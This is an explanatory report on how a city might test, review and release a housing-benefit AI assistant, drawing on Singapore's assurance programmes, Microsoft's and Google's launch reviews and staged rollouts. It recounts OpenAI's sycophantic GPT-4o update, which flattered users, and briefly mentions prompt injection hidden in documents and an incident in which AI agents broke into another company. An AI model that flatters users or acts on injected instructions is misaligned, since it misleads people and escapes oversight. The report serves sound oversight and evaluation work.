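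Resaro and the airline considered five risks: inaccurate answers, offensive content, bias, privacy violations and attacks. They took account of existing safeguards, such as instructions placed before and after each traveller's question, and concluded that inaccurate or incomplete answers were the main remaining risk. The airline had reached the same conclusion in its own risk assessment. The test therefore didn't include attacks on the assistant.

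The airline supplied the questions from its internal tests, with approved answers and the documents that each answer required. Resaro used these to build a set of 2,800 questions. About a third were altered versions of the airline's questions, with synonyms or spelling mistakes, and a language model generated the rest.

In the first stage, Resaro measured whether the final answers were correct:

1. A language model split each answer, and the approved answer to the same question, into separate factual claims.
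2. A model judge checked whether the approved answer supported each claim that the assistant made. The share it supported is the answer's precision.
3. The judge then checked whether the assistant had included each claim in the approved answer. The share it included is the answer's recall.
4. Resaro combined the two shares into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

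Suppose the approved answer to the question about the son has four claims: another adult can reduce the benefit, the resident must report the change, the form is online, and the office has a phone line. If the assistant omits only the duty to report, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is about 0.86. It gets the same scores if it omits only the phone line, even though the city's scoring guide treats the first answer as materially wrong and the second as nearly perfect.

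In the second stage, Resaro looked for the causes of errors. It measured the precision and recall of the document search, and how many claims in an answer came from the retrieved documents. If the search performed worse on the altered questions, for example, the airline would know to improve it.

Resaro published no scores from either stage. Its account mentions a recall of 0.95 only to explain what such a number would mean. Other testers can copy the method, but travellers can't learn from the account how often the assistant is wrong.

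Resaro suggests future tests should give more weight to important claims, run each question several times and measure how readable the answers are. The approved answers came from the airline or a language model, so some may have been wrong or outdated. No question came from a random sample of real travellers, so even a published score would have been a poor estimate of the error rate in daily use.

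Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a later test of an assistant that the Singapore Academy of Law had built to answer lawyers' questions. Resaro found that general methods for generating test questions weren't suited to law, because a newer judgment can replace an older one and a small change in a question's wording can change the correct answer. The city will have the same problem with benefit rules, so an outside firm would need the city's officers, or preferably an independent welfare lawyer, to check its questions and answers.

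### From the pilot to accredited testers

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The new cases included a medical guidance chatbot for junior doctors and one that gives children emotional support.

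IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* sets out the terms on which outside firms test deployers' applications. The deployer and tester publish a case study about the risks, methods and difficulties, but keep the test results confidential unless they agree to share them. Regulators may observe, though a participant can refuse. Nobody certifies the application. Deployers may get help with the fees. IMDA and the foundation warn that a testing firm may hope to win paid work, particularly if it has already done a free test.

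A deployer choosing a testing firm may not know how to recognise a good one. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, noted that there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm when the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026.

According to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, AI Verify Foundation compares the testing services a firm offers with guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. On 14 October 2026, IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

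All five firms had taken part in the 2025 pilot, which IMDA drew on when it wrote the Starter Kit. They therefore helped shape the guidelines that the foundation now uses to assess them. This is hard to avoid in a new field, because few others have the experience, but it could put a newcomer with a better method at a disadvantage.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation covers only particular kinds of testing. On the day it named the five firms, IMDA also released a separate guide to testing agents. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), the guide covers which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. A firm that is good at scoring answers may have little experience with these checks, which would matter if the city added a feature that submits forms.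 For security tests, the city could also look for a firm accredited by CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST has opened a scheme for firms that test generative AI.

The foundation says that an accredited tester's report doesn't guarantee a safe product. The report covers only the agreed risks and the version tested, and the deployer is still responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

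### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. A certified organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, oversee its suppliers, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor reads the records and interviews staff to check whether the organisation does these things.

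National accreditation bodies decide which certification firms are competent to award the certificate. In Britain that body is UKAS. BSI was the first firm UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and it also has Dutch accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

None of these people has to ask the benefits assistant a question. The standard requires an organisation to evaluate its AI systems but sets no minimum accuracy. Auditors also work from samples. If the city has ten AI products, the auditor might read the records of three, and the benefits assistant might not be among them. A certificate is evidence that the city would probably notice and deal with a bad test result, but it doesn't show that the assistant's test results were good.

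Each certificate also has a stated scope. The certification that Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024 covered four services, including Bedrock, which hosts models for customers. Anthropic announced a certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for Microsoft 365 Copilot the same year. If the city's assistant runs on a certified cloud service, the certificate covers how the supplier manages that service, but not the city's system prompt, documents or filters, where many of the assistant's mistakes will start.

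The certificate can still help the city choose a supplier. The city can't inspect how a large company handles incidents or tests new versions of a model, but an auditor has at least looked at the procedures. The city should read the certificate's scope first and then ask for test results.

A standard for product tests may follow. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Participants in the pilot had asked for such a standard so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. Results may currently differ because many firms use private tools and don't want to reveal how those tools work.

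### Where the European standards stand

European standards organisations are writing technical standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to use these "harmonised standards". But once the EU has listed one in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have this legal effect.

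The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The only one published by October 2026, on quality management, again concerns how a provider organises its work. Providers have official guidance on their procedures, but none yet on how to measure a high-risk system's accuracy or its resistance to attack. An outside tester also lacks this guidance, so it can report that an assistant answered 98% of test questions correctly, but not that this result satisfies the Act.

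The Act doesn't require the city to hire an outside assessor for any version of its benefits system, so an outside review would be voluntary. Even for the version that assesses eligibility, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires independent assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need them under other laws, such as many medical devices.

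### Outside evaluators at Microsoft

Large AI developers also use outsiders, partly for knowledge their own staff lack. In its 2026 report, Microsoft says it worked over the previous year with ten firms that have general experience in AI risk and red teaming. It used another eight firms and government research institutes for severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Few people can tell whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous substance would work, and some of these experts work for governments.

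Microsoft has agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators with national security expertise can examine how Microsoft's models respond to misuse and to attempts to bypass safeguards. The company has also started an alliance with 18 universities on six continents for red teaming that needs specialist or regional knowledge.

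Outside testers don't need a technical background. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated Copilot Health, which answers personal health questions. The city could copy this kind of evaluation more easily than the agreements with governments. Five welfare advisers with a list of difficult cases might find more errors in the benefits assistant than a firm that specialises in attacks.

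Microsoft describes who these evaluators are but not what they found or what it changed as a result. Withholding the findings is understandable for weapons, since a published weakness could help an attacker, but less understandable for a health assistant, where patients could use the error rates. The public has to trust Microsoft's account of the outside tests much as it has to trust its account of the internal ones.

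### Independence, access and publication

It is hard to find an outsider who is independent, has full access and can test a system before its release. Reporters and the Comptroller's auditors both examined New York's MyCity chatbot. The reporters could question it without permission and published what they found, but they couldn't see the system prompt or the city's records. The auditors could ask for records and also published their findings, but their report came more than two years after the launch.

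A hired firm can test the assistant before release and examine how it works inside. But the client chooses the firm, pays it and helps decide what it tests. A firm that wants another contract has a reason to judge the assistant leniently, even if nobody asks it to. The client's influence over the scope can matter more than pressure over the results. If the contract covers accuracy but not attacks, an honest report won't show that the assistant follows hidden instructions.

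Clients can also affect which test results readers see. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* compared AI tools for lawyers on seven tasks. LexisNexis initially took part with its tool, Lexis+AI, but withdrew from the sections that Vals AI published. It may have had a good reason, but if companies can withdraw after a test, the published scores will tend to make the market look better than it is.

Cost limits what an outside test can prove. Many pairs in Singapore's pilot spent a combined 50 to 100 hours per pair. At an assumed €100 an hour, that would cost the city €5,000 to €10,000, which is modest for a public service. But a test of that size usually had only a few hundred cases. A test with 300 randomly chosen questions could show that the assistant's error rate was below 2% only if it gave no more than one materially wrong answer. A good assistant, with a true error rate of 1.2%, would pass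 about one time in eight.

The city would therefore get more from an outside firm by asking it to look for faults and to check the city's own large test. The firm could draw the random sample of questions itself, rescore some of the answers without seeing the officers' scores, and confirm that the city tested the version it plans to release. This costs much less than repeating the whole test, and it addresses the main reason to doubt the results, which is that the city scored the test itself.

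Some of the conflict of interest can be dealt with in the contract:

- The city's audit office, not the product team, chooses the firm.
- The firm can add risks to the list, and its report names any that it wanted to test but couldn't.
- The firm sees the system prompt and the retrieved passages, but uses invented households instead of residents' files.
- The city agrees before the test to publish the scores, the number of questions and the version, whatever the result. It can hold back the wording of successful attacks until the developers have fixed them.

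The publication clause is probably the hardest to get approved, because a bad score could embarrass the city. It would also do the most to convince the tenants' group.

The developers will keep changing the assistant after the firm finishes its test. The city can add some of the firm's questions to its pipeline and pay the firm to keep the rest secret for a second test.

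## The release decision: evidence, reviewers and authority

By the time the outside firm delivers its report, the city has dozens of documents about the assistant but has not yet decided whether residents may use it. It makes that decision at the gate between the test build and the limited release, and again, with newer evidence, before general release.

### The evidence file and its reviewers

The team first puts its documents in one place, the evidence file, which holds:

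- the intended use, the risk level and the impact assessment
- the requirements and pass marks, with their dates and versions
- the test results, with the hashes that identify the version tested
- the red team's findings, and what the developers did about each one
- the outside firm's report
- a plan for closing the assistant or restoring an earlier version

Someone outside the team then checks the file. A member of the city's audit office might pick five results and trace each one to the answers it was based on. If the file gives an accuracy of 97%, the auditor counts the answers and asks what the total includes. In New York, auditors didn't ask that question about the MyCity chatbot until it had been open for nearly two years.

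Four specialists read the parts that concern them and try the assistant themselves:

- **Legal.** The lawyer confirms the risk category, checks that the page tells residents they are using an AI system, and reads the contract with the model supplier to see who pays if a wrong answer costs someone money.
- **Privacy.** Residents will type about debts, illness and violence at home, even if the page asks them not to. The reviewer finds out how long the city keeps these messages, who can read them and whether the supplier may train a model on them.
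- **Security.** The reviewer checks the assistant's permissions and its outdated software, and also who can edit the city's documents, because anyone who can change a page on lodgers can change the answers about lodgers.
- **Accessibility.** The reviewer uses the assistant with only a keyboard, then with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud for blind people. If the answer appears word by word, the screen reader may keep interrupting itself.

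Each reviewer records that they object, that they don't object, or that they have too little evidence to judge. An objection should include what would resolve it, so that the developers know what to do next. When two reviewers disagree, someone with authority over both has to choose. For example, the security reviewer may want to keep the logs for a year to investigate attacks, while the privacy reviewer wants the city to delete them after 30 days.

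### The approver and the possible outcomes

That person is the approver, in this case the head of housing. A committee can advise, but if eight people approve a product together, each can assume someone else read the test results. The approver also needs the power to shut down the assistant later, or they will be committing the city to a product they can't stop.

The approver has four choices:

1. **Approve.** The product meets every requirement, and the approver accepts the risks that remain.
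2. **Approve with conditions.** The release can go ahead if, for example, the city deletes the logs after 30 days. Each condition has an owner and a date.
3. **Refuse.** The approver gives reasons and describes what would change the decision.
4. **Grant an exception.** The product goes ahead although it fails a requirement, for a limited time and with some other protection for the people affected.

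Unlike a condition, which leaves every requirement in force, an exception suspends one. An exception with no end date changes the city's standard without anyone agreeing to the change. If teams keep asking for exceptions to the same requirement, the city should find out whether the requirement is wrong or teams are not taking it seriously.

A condition can also limit a release to what the evidence covers. Microsoft did research with potential users before it released Copilot Health, then opened the product to selected US adults to match the research participants.

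Some requirements should have no exceptions. When Microsoft deploys another company's application, its teams record the remaining risks and their reasons for going ahead, but they can't go ahead with a Restricted Use. The city could likewise allow no exceptions to the rule that the assistant has no access to residents' files.

### The benefits assistant's release record

An approver won't read the whole evidence file, so the team summarises it on one page. Suppose the page for the first version looks like this:

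| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Product | Housing benefit assistant, version 1.0. Explains the rules and doesn't assess claims |
| Request | Limited release to 1,000 residents, 1 March to 12 April 2027 |
| Risk level | High under the city's own questions; probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act |
| Materially wrong answers | 25 of 2,000, or 1.3% (interval 0.8% to 1.8%). Pass mark 2%. Met |
| Unhelpful answers | 11%. Pass mark 15%. Met |
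| Language | Formal English 97%, misspelt English 95.5%, Spanish 93%. Pass mark 95% in each. **Not met** |
| Equal treatment | 300 pairs of questions; no difference in what residents can claim. Met |
| Appeals | Every answer that should explain how to appeal does so. Met |
| Access to an officer | All 40 test callers reached one within a working day. Met |
| Reviews | Legal, security and accessibility: no objection. Privacy: no objection if the city deletes logs after 30 days |
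| Attacks and outside test | No serious finding open; four minor ones accepted |
| Remaining risk | Two or three materially wrong answers a day in the limited release; about 60 a day at full use |
| Objection | The equality officer opposes any release with Spanish answers at this standard |
| Signatures | Head of housing. An exception also needs the city's chief executive |

The row on remaining risk matters because "1.3%, met" makes the problem sound solved. By signing, the head of housing also accepts that, at 5,000 questions a day, about 60 residents a day may get an answer that could make them lose money or a legal right. A manager who would hesitate to accept the risk in those terms shouldn't approve the release on the basis of the percentage.

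The chief executive has to sign exceptions because the head of housing has a stake in the release. If the assistant works, the housing department will get fewer phone calls.

### Deciding with one requirement unmet

The assistant answered 186 of 200 Spanish questions correctly (93%), four short of the 95% pass mark. With a sample of this size, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 96%, so it may already meet the requirement, or it may get as many as one Spanish answer in nine wrong. The team has to show that the assistant meets the requirement, and it hasn't done so. Rerunning the test until the score reaches 95% wouldn't show it either.

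The officers next read the 14 failures. Nine have the same cause. When someone asks in Spanish about a change in the household, retrieval misses the page on reporting changes, and the answer leaves out the duty to report. These residents could end up owing the city money. The developers think they can fix this in about three weeks by adding Spanish documents.

The city could release the assistant as it is, with a warning in Spanish that answers may be less accurate. This would be the worst of its options, because the people most likely to get a wrong answer are also the least able to check it against documents in English.

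It could delay the release for everybody. This would do little harm, since residents would keep phoning the housing office for three more weeks. If the developers needed only a few days, a delay would clearly be the best option.

The city could also release the assistant but send every question in Spanish to a Spanish-speaking officer. Those residents would get correct answers, but only during office hours. The service would still be unequal, so this option would need an exception. The city would learn three weeks earlier how residents use the assistant, and it would collect real questions in Spanish for the next test.

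For a limited release, the third option is defensible. The record might read: "This release is exempt from the language requirement until 12 April. Officers answer questions in Spanish. There will be no general release until Spanish reaches 95% on new questions." The city keeps the equality officer's objection in the record, next to its reason for going ahead.

The exception creates more work before 1 March. The assistant now contains a step that detects Spanish, so it is no longer the version the team tested. The team has to run the pipeline again and try questions that mix the two languages.

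If the team had asked for general release on the same evidence, the head of housing should have refused. Once the English service was open to everyone, the team would have been under less pressure to repair the Spanish one, and a six-week inequality could easily have lasted for years.

### Launch reviews at Microsoft and Google

At Microsoft, a council of senior executives led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, meets quarterly to oversee the responsible AI programme. Below the council, leaders in each division put its policies into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help teams with daily work. The central Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Uses reviews.

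The Sensitive Uses programme began in 2019 and had handled just over 1,900 cases by June 2026. Roughly a quarter of them, more than 450, arrived in the last 12 months. Teams also submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases during that year. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

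Google reviews models and applications separately. It describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves the release of models. Applications go through the company's launch software, a central review by risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet, which advises on long-term risks and opportunities from artificial general intelligence but doesn't approve launches.

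The two arrangements are more alike than their names suggest, because both companies have central experts as well as reviewers closer to the products. Microsoft publishes the number of cases, but Google does not publish the number of launches or reviews.

Neither company discloses in its 2026 report how many products it refused, delayed or released under an exception. Microsoft gives a figure of 2,500, but in different parts of its report it describes these as cases submitted for guidance, reviews it conducted and releases it assessed, so readers can't tell how many of the products reached the public. Microsoft does give one example of a check that can stop a release. Teams working on its Ask Microsoft web agent, which answers customers' questions about products, halt deployment if the agent misses its quality targets, though Microsoft doesn't report whether that has ever happened.

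A count of refusals would be less useful than a count of products that changed because of a review. If a company refused none of its 450 most sensitive products, its reviewers may have had no power, or teams may have fixed every problem before the decision. Outsiders would have good evidence that the reviews mattered if reviewers had refused five products and made teams redesign 120.

### Copilot Cowork's review

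Microsoft describes in some detail the review of Copilot Cowork, its agent for office workers. A user might ask Cowork to turn meeting notes into a report, email it to colleagues and arrange a follow-up, and Cowork carries out each step in Microsoft's office software.

In Cowork's Sensitive Uses review, the reviewers worked with the company's AI red team and identified three main groups of risks: attacks, including instructions hidden in documents or web pages; harmful content; and inaccurate or unreliable work. The product team then wrote its own evaluations to measure these risks, and added safeguards:

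- Cowork asks the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email.
- It can open only what the user can already open.
- It refuses to assess an individual employee's performance, or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race.
- It warns the user when it suspects a hidden instruction.
- It labels its output, so that people who receive an email know that AI helped to write it.

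Microsoft released Cowork in late March 2026 to customers in its early-access programme, called Frontier, and to customers generally in June.

The account describes a sensible order of work but gives little detail about the results. Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks. It doesn't state what the resistance was higher than, how many attacks the team tried or how many succeeded. It also doesn't name the approver or list the risks that person accepted. A city official who receives a release record with similar gaps should send it back.

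The product also changed between the two releases. According to Petri's *Microsoft Releases Copilot Cowork to Automate Enterprise Workflows Across Microsoft 365*, the June version added plugins from other companies and web browsing. Both give an attacker new places to hide instructions. Reviewers could learn little about these features from three months of early use without them, and Microsoft's account doesn't show whether anyone reviewed them separately.

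### What an application card discloses

Customers get a separate document called an application card, which explains what a product is for, how it works and where it fails. Microsoft introduced the format in 2026 and had published 20 cards for applications and platform services by the time of its report. On 17 February, it retired the Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot and moved the information to a card.

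Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork covers the intended uses, models, limits, safeguards and kinds of test. Microsoft acknowledges that Cowork works best in English, may misunderstand vague instructions and may not finish complicated tasks. The company doesn't check the custom skills that users write for Cowork, and it advises organisations to start with a pilot group.

Microsoft tested whether Cowork completed tasks and used the right recipients and dates, and whether an attacker could make it act without approval. The card's long section on evaluations describes what ideal and poor results would look like, but it gives no scores, pass marks or numbers of test cases, and it does not cover the review decision.

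In the card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft defines good performance broadly, as doing what users expect, because two people may disagree about how useful the same answer is. That is fair for a task like writing a birthday speech, but whether an email went to the right person can be checked, and Microsoft could publish how often Cowork gets that right.

Cards can also fall behind the product. Cowork's card lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while Petri names Opus 4.8 among the models at the June release. Microsoft has also made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models available in Cowork. Without a score for each model, customers can't tell whether these changes made the agent more or less safe.

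The documents also describe Cowork's main safeguard differently. According to the card, Cowork shows a preview and asks for approval before any sensitive action, unless the user has chosen "Don't ask again" for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's transparency report adds that Cowork doesn't need approval if the user gave permission in the original instructions. If a user writes, "Summarise this and send it to the project team," the report suggests that Cowork might send the email immediately, although the card suggests that the user will see it first. An organisation that relies on the preview to catch mistakes should test this before giving Cowork to staff.

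The city should also read the card because its advice on housing and benefits is inconsistent. Microsoft tells customers to avoid uses that could affect people's access to housing or welfare benefits, but further down it advises them to "exercise caution" when they use Cowork for decisions about housing or government benefits. A housing officer could cite the card for or against using Cowork on a claim, so the city should follow the stricter advice.

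The city can publish a better card than these for its own assistant. Its release record already includes the scores, the failed Spanish test and the exception, and residents could read all of that in two minutes.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave an unusually open account of its bad decision to release an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

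OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that the company had before the launch:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users | Able to block a launch, but not designed to find flattery |
| Trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version |
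| Experts who talked with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the experts.

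The user trial was weak evidence because it judged the new version partly by the same kind of ratings used to train it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A model trained to earn thumbs up would do well in such a trial. Residents might likewise prefer a benefits assistant that tells them everything will be fine.

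OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that new versions had to pass, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems.

It is easier to side with the experts after the fact. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, and if one vague worry could stop any release, few would go out. But the company could have delayed the update for a few days while testers wrote down what bothered them and checked for it in a hundred conversations.

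Afterwards OpenAI said it would change its launch process. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the evidence was an expert's judgement and the numbers looked good. OpenAI would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations, because it hadn't announced this one, expecting it to be subtle.

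The city can easily copy the first change. If a benefits officer thinks the assistant sounds too reassuring, the release record should include the comment, and the head of housing should ask for a short test of that concern before signing.

### Deadlines, incentives and the freedom to object

Such a rule works only if people have the time and confidence to use it. Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in related jobs. Most were uncertain what responsible use meant. Many assumed another team was handling it, and their employers gave them few clear incentives to do it. Support from senior leaders helped. Without it, some product managers took small steps that didn't need permission, such as an extra check within their own team. These steps are useful, but they can't stop a bad launch.

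Specialist ethics staff face their own difficulties. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. Their employers organised work around product launches and rewarded measurable results, which ethics work seldom produced. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these staff depended on, and they took personal risks when they raised a problem. The interviews explain why a company with good rules and capable reviewers can still release a product that worried those reviewers, but they can't show how often a deadline overrides a reviewer.

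The city can remove some of the pressure. The mayor shouldn't announce a launch date before the decision, and the project plan should include time to fix what reviewers find. If managers judge the developers only by the launch date, the developers will treat every objection as a delay.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether reviewers are free to object. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

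The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

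OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company can have good reasons for rules that protect sensitive information, but it can also use them to silence people. If the remaining reviewers don't know what their colleagues did wrong, their safest course is to share less with outside evaluators, including things those evaluators need.

An employer can reduce this uncertainty by writing down in advance what reviewers may share and with whom. Microsoft says it updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover concerns about AI, although it doesn't report how many employees have used it. In the EU, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer who reports to top management, and they may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. The city could give its other AI product reviewers the same protection.

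### Central review or review inside the team

These cases bear on an old disagreement about where in a company reviewers should work. A central office sees many products, so it can treat similar cases alike and remember past problems. Its staff also don't work for the manager who wants to launch. But they see each product only briefly. If Microsoft's central reviewers spent 40 hours on each of 2,500 cases, the company would need about 60 full-time reviewers. In practice, a central office has to give most products a light check and trust what the product teams have written.

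Reviewers inside a product team know about recent changes, such as an edit to the system prompt, and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. But they may lack independence, because the same manager may control both the launch date and their next promotion.

In the GPT-4o case, the people closest to the model noticed that something was off, and no central office with the same test scores would have done better. But no rule gave their doubts weight in the release decision. This suggests having the team look for problems and people outside it decide on exceptions.

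A city can do this without a new department. A benefits officer works with the developers from the first prototype and can add an objection to the release record, and nobody else may delete that objection. The audit office checks the evidence, and the chief executive signs exceptions. The team can decide alone on low-risk tools, which leaves outside reviewers more time for products that could cost residents money.

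## After approval: limited release, monitoring and renewed review

The head of housing's approval expires on 12 April 2027. It covers one version of the assistant, 1,000 residents and six weeks, because the evidence doesn't support a wider release. After that, the head of housing must decide again, this time using residents' real questions and the assistant's answers. More decisions will follow for as long as the city runs the service, because the assistant, the documents and the questions keep changing.

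### The first 700 questions

Suppose the city invites only 250 of the 1,000 residents for the first two weeks. Together they ask 50 questions a day, which is 1% of the traffic the city expects at full release. That makes 700 questions over the two weeks, and officers can read every answer in 35 hours if each takes three minutes.

Suppose also that the assistant gives the wrong deadline for an appeal once in 1,000 answers. If the officers read every answer for two weeks, 700 in all, they have about a 50% chance (0.999⁷⁰⁰) of never seeing this error. If they then release the assistant to everybody and it receives 5,000 questions a day, the error would happen about five times a day.

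Officers will see the common faults. If the assistant's error rate is still 1.3%, they should find about nine materially wrong answers among the 700. The chance of finding none is about one in 10,000, so if they do find none, it is more likely that they are scoring too generously or that conversations are missing from the log.

As the release grows, officers can no longer read everything. Suppose they read 50 randomly chosen answers a day:

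| Stage | Questions | Answers officers read | Chance the rare fault occurs | Chance officers read an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 residents, two weeks | 700 | 700 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 residents, four weeks | 5,600 | 1,400 | Over 99% | 75% |
| One website visitor in five, two weeks | 14,000 | 700 | Over 99% | 50% |

Giving more people access makes the fault almost certain to occur, but officers won't find it any sooner unless they read more answers or someone complains.

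The city should invite residents at random from its list of claimants and record how many decline. *Please test your AI agents like at all*, advice from the research firm Forrester, instead recommends testing with a "user champion group" of people who volunteer or whom the company selects. Volunteers for a trial of a benefits chatbot are probably more comfortable with computers than most claimants.

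### Conditions for each expansion

The city should write down the conditions for each expansion before it has any results to defend. Before inviting the other 750 residents, it might require that no serious fault is unresolved and that officers have found fewer than 22 materially wrong answers among the 700. With 22 or more, the whole confidence interval would lie above the 2% pass mark. This is a loose test, suitable only for a small expansion.

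Before opening the assistant to one website visitor in five, the city needs stronger evidence:

- The upper end of the interval is below 2%. With 26 materially wrong answers among the 2,100 that officers have read, the interval runs from 0.8% to 1.8%, which is good enough.
- Spanish answers reach 95% on new questions.
- The housing office can handle the calls. If 11% of answers are unhelpful, about 22 a day send people to the phone during the limited release, but 550 a day would do so at full traffic. The 40 test callers who each reached an officer within a working day don't show that the office can manage this.

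For the Spanish fix, the developers are adding documents to the collection that retrieval searches, which could also change answers in English. The version that the city wants to release in April will therefore differ from the one residents used in March, so the team has to test it again. The stage with one visitor in five will be its first real use.

Microsoft also expanded Ask Microsoft, its web agent for product questions, in stages, and the team could pause or reverse a change. Google phases the worldwide expansion of its models and products to leave time for safety work on each language and region. The city's problem with Spanish shows why phasing expansion is sensible.

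### Copilot Health

People ask more than 50 million health questions a day across Microsoft's consumer products. Copilot Health gives them a separate space for these questions, where they can add their medical records and data from wearable devices. During Copilot Health's Sensitive Uses review, the product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two particular risks.

One concern was that Copilot Health's answers might not come from credible sources. The team used a published framework from the National Academy of Medicine to choose sources. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, Copilot Health also shows cards written by Harvard Health.

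The other risk was that a user might leave out something important. Someone asking about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. Copilot Health therefore asks follow-up questions if the user agrees.

Before the release, the team ran automated tests designed with clinicians, red-teamed the product, and had more than 250 clinicians and some members of the public judge its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. In May 2026, Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States, similar to those in its user research.

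Clinicians can judge whether a source is credible, but they are less suited to testing for missing information because they already know which details matter, such as the flight. Evidence of how often patients ignore or misunderstand a follow-up question has to come from patients, and a limited release can provide it if someone looks for it.

Microsoft says it is phasing the release to gather feedback and make the product more useful. But feedback is a poor way to find the most dangerous answers, because a person whom the assistant wrongly reassures about a blood clot may give it a thumbs up. Users similarly liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Microsoft hasn't published how many people were in the first group, how often answers were wrong, or what conditions must be met before it admits more people.

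Microsoft would need new research before opening Copilot Health to teenagers or to another country, because medicine names and the ways of reaching a doctor differ.

### Products that passed their tests and then failed

In 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat ran several surveys asking companies whether AI products had failed after passing internal tests. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had shipped an agent or feature within 12 months that passed the tests but later failed in use.

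In June, VentureBeat asked 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees whether they had deployed something that passed internal evaluations and then caused a "customer-facing failure". Half said yes, and a quarter said it had happened more than once, according to *The agent evaluation gap*. The July figure was just under half, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*.

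In the August survey of 140 respondents, 61% of those whose organisations test before release reported a customer-facing failure (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*), which is well outside Kota's range. In October, 42% of respondents who test before release said that failures had slipped past testing, but only about half of those failures reached customers. The 42% is therefore not comparable with the June figure, which counted only failures that customers saw.

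Even the June percentage is ambiguous, because it is unclear which organisations it covers. VentureBeat describes it as half of the organisations that run evaluations, but the published breakdown includes 8% that run none before deployment. Excluding that 8% would raise the share to 54%.

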